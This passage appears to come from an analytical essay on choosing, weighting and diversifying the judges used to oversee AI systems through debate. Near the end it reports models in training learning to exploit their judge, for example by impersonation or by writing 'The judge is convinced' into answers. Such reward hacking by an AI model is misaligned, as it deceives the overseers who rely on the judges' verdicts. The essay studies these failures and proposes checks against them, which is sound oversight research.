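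Khan and colleagues chose 21 of their 30 trained judges partly for agreeing with one another. Those judges did well, but they had also practiced for weeks, so the result does not show whether selecting for agreement helped. A developer may have to test judges on questions with known answers, including outputs with seeded errors, and hope that the skill carries over to questions without known answers.

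Nobody appears to have tested whether people who judge AI debates well in one subject also do so in others. Evidence on face recognition suggests that skill transfers partially. Stantić, Pounder and colleagues found that super-recognisers do better on separate measures of perceiving, remembering and matching faces (*Individuals who are ‘super recognisers’ show superior performance on independent measures*, 2025). But Dunn and colleagues found that super-recognisers had a smaller advantage in matching bodies with the faces hidden, and none in remembering the scene where they had first seen a face. The seven super-recognisers Towler and colleagues tested most thoroughly beat ordinary people by about three standard deviations on faces, and by 0.9 on fingerprints and other objects.

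How well skill transfers from the tested subject to the one being judged may matter more than the length of the test. If skill in the two subjects correlates at .5, and judges vary equally in both, the gain from selection halves. A 400-question test in the wrong subject would then select judges who are about 70% accurate, compared with 72% for a 40-question test in the right one.

The evidence on training is also indirect. Forensic examiners, unlike super-recognisers, seem to owe their skill to training and long practice, so people can learn at least one difficult kind of comparison. Judges in AI oversight experiments have often improved during the experiment, but the cause is unclear without a randomly chosen group that received no training. Liu and colleagues, who ran the detective debates, suggest giving judges a checklist for rating the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections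 before they decide. They point out that such procedures have made court judges' decisions more consistent. Consistency would be useful only if the judges were consistently right, so a developer would have to measure accuracy separately.

### Weighting verdicts by confidence

A developer can give weaker judges' verdicts less weight instead of removing those judges. AISI suggests pooling confidence-weighted ratings with techniques like those of Bahrami and colleagues (2010). In that study, *Optimally Interacting Minds*, pairs of people looked at two brief displays and decided which contained an odd one out. If they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. When the two were about equally good at seeing the odd one out, they did better together than the better one did alone.

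Bahrami and colleagues explained this with a model in which people tell each other how strong their evidence seems relative to their own usual uncertainty. The pair adds up the two reports and follows the total. If s₁ and s₂ measure each person's sensitivity, the pair's sensitivity is:

(s₁ + s₂) ÷ √2

Two judges who are each right 75% of the time would reach 83% together. But a judge who is right 75% of the time and one who is right 55% of the time would reach only 71%, because the weaker judge feels just as sure and the pair gives both reports equal weight. In this model, a partner has to be right at least 61% of the time to help someone who is right 75% of the time. A developer who knows both judges' records can avoid the loss by giving the weaker judge less weight, but even the best weighting would bring the pair to only 75.4%, barely better than the stronger judge alone.

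With more than two judges, the developer can multiply odds. Suppose one judge is 90% sure of answer A, two others are each 60% sure of answer B, and before anyone gave a verdict the two answers were equally likely. If the judges are calibrated and their mistakes are independent, the odds in favour of A are:

(.90 ÷ .10) ÷ (.60 ÷ .40)² = 4 to 1

If one judge picks answer A with 90% confidence and two others pick answer B with 60% confidence each, the majority vote favours B. But A is 80% likely to be right, assuming that the two answers started out equally likely, the ratings are accurate and the judges err independently. If the first judge's "90%" verdicts are right only 70% of the time, the odds fall to about even. Weighting therefore works only as well as the developer knows how often each judge is right at each confidence rating.

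Measuring a judge's calibration takes a lot of data. A judge who is right only 75% of the time when claiming 90% confidence still has about a one-in-four chance of getting at least nine out of ten such verdicts right. AISI's idea of giving less weight to poorly calibrated raters would therefore need many more than ten confident verdicts from each rater.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested weighted voting after AI debates. The debates were about little-known facts from ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the participants began with a mistaken view of the general subject.

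In the main debate condition, judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Verdicts were also more accurate when judges' final confidence was high. Across this group and another that went on to discuss the question, 61% of verdicts after the debate were right. Of the 28% given with confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right.

When Carro and colleagues combined these verdicts into group decisions, plain majority voting was right 62.5% of the time and confidence-weighted voting 65.3%. They describe weighted voting as the most accurate method, but the percentages fit 72 groups, so weighting got only two more groups right. Most of the improvement came from reading the debate, since the groups' weighted votes had been right only 46% of the time beforehand. Discussion made no difference, with accuracy at 63% before it and 62% after.

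### When most people are confidently wrong

*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) showed that pairs can benefit from confidence without talking, simply by using the more confident person's answer. This worked well on questions that most people got right, but it made results worse on questions that most people got wrong, because the people who made the common mistake were also the most confident.

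Suppose 70% of judges are right about a question, and those who are right are always more confident. Taking the answer of the more confident of two judges gives a wrong answer only if both are wrong, so accuracy rises from 70% to 91%. Now suppose a question misleads 70% of judges, and the misled judges are always more confident. This method then gives the right answer only if both judges are right, so accuracy falls from 30% to 9%.

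If most questions are of the first kind, the rule raises accuracy overall but makes the remaining errors look more certain. Training an AI system to win approval may produce more questions of the second kind, because the mistakes that survive training are the ones that convince people. Confidence weights that worked before training could therefore do harm afterwards. To check, a developer can have judges assess the newly trained model's answers to questions with known answers, then compare confident and hesitant judges on each type of question. If the confident judges are right less often on some type, the developer should stop weighting by confidence there.

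Unweighted majority voting has a similar weakness. Condorcet's jury theorem implies that the majority of a large group of independent judges will almost always be right if each judge is right slightly more than half the time, and almost always wrong if each is right slightly less than half the time. Irving and Askell mention both cases.

### Judges who share a blind spot

Selection could make this worse, because one test may pick people who think alike. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that treating related pieces of evidence as independent leads to overconfidence, and the same applies to related verdicts. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time on three-quarters of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, for an average of 65%. A panel of three such judges reaches only 70%, and even a very large panel cannot exceed 75%, because it will get the other quarter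 of the questions wrong.

It is best to choose a panel whose members make different mistakes, even if some of them score slightly lower alone. In support of this, Towler and colleagues found that statistically combining the ratings of different kinds of face expert reliably raised accuracy. Forensic laboratories that submitted a joint answer also scored 97%, well above either kind of individual expert, although the researchers do not know how each laboratory reached its decisions.

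Carro and colleagues saw a related effect in panels of AI judges after assigning the judges true or false beliefs. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer during discussion (26%) than a wrong one (18%). In seven-judge panels of different models with different personas, a minority judge was less likely to abandon a right answer (11%) than a wrong one (28%), and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The experiment varied the models and personas together, so we can't tell which kind of diversity helped. The results are also weak evidence about people, who did not gain from discussion.

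Developers could also use AI judges instead of selected people. Rahman and colleagues report that in the COVID-19 debates, AI judges given the backgrounds and beliefs of human participants were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people. But an AI judge may already know the answer to a published factual question, so good scores on such questions do not show that it could weigh arguments about something it does not know. Without assigned beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 85% of Carro and colleagues' questions before reading any debate and 79% afterwards, a fall that was not quite statistically significant.

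### Whose views count

Irving and Askell warn that any filter for choosing judges needs careful checking for bias. Selecting people who agree with the majority would remove those with unusual views, including some who are right. A test written in one style of English, or drawn from one academic field, could also unintentionally exclude whole groups.

Testing judges for skill is defensible where a question has a right answer, and it sometimes reduces bias. People generally recognise faces of their own race better than faces of other races. Dodson cites research in which this gap was large among weak recognisers but almost absent among strong ones. So a panel selected for face-recognition skill might treat suspects of different races more equally than a panel chosen at random.

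That defence fails for questions about values. If people disagree about what an AI system ought to do, a developer cannot use a test to identify the accurate ones without assuming whose values are correct. The developer could use selected judges for factual disputes and a broad sample of people for disputes about values. Many oversight questions involve both, so someone would first have to separate the factual part from the part about values. For the factual part, the developer should at least publish how many people from each group passed the test, and check whether those who failed do worse on new questions.

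### Models that learn to exploit the panel

An AI system trained on the verdicts of 20 people can learn what those 20 people overlook. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes this happening in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where an AI judge replaces human raters. When the model in training was the only one to address the judge, it learned tricks such as impersonation and writing "The judge is convinced" in its answer.

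Debate made up for much of the judge's weakness, but the model still gradually learned to exploit it. When the first model had one more turn to answer its opponent, a weaker judge became almost as accurate as a stronger judge had been without that turn. But the weaker judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones still declined during training, about as fast as the stronger judge's. A human panel gives far fewer verdicts than an AI judge, which should slow this process. However, developers often train a reward model to imitate human ratings, and the AI system can then practise against the imitation without limit.

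The developer could replace the panel's members regularly and keep a second panel whose verdicts it never uses in training. If the first panel approves more and more of the model's answers while the second does not, the model has probably learned the first panel's peculiarities. This check misses weaknesses that both panels share. Liu and colleagues point out that their rhetorical devices swayed people without being tailored to anyone, so a fresh panel might fall for them too. *Can we trust the judge*, a forum post about debate, describes a proposal by Buhl and colleagues to find such weaknesses by training one AI system to expose flaws in the answers of another, which is kept fixed.

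Too much agreement among judges can be a warning. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan argues that when someone powerful has pressured a court or jury into a verdict, the best defence against forced agreement is to refuse to convict on it. Five independent AI judges who are each right 72% of the time would all agree on only about a fifth of questions. A panel may also be unanimous because a question is easy. But if it agrees much more often on a new model's answers than on equally difficult questions with known answers, the developer should find out what persuaded the judges before counting their five verdicts as five pieces of evidence.
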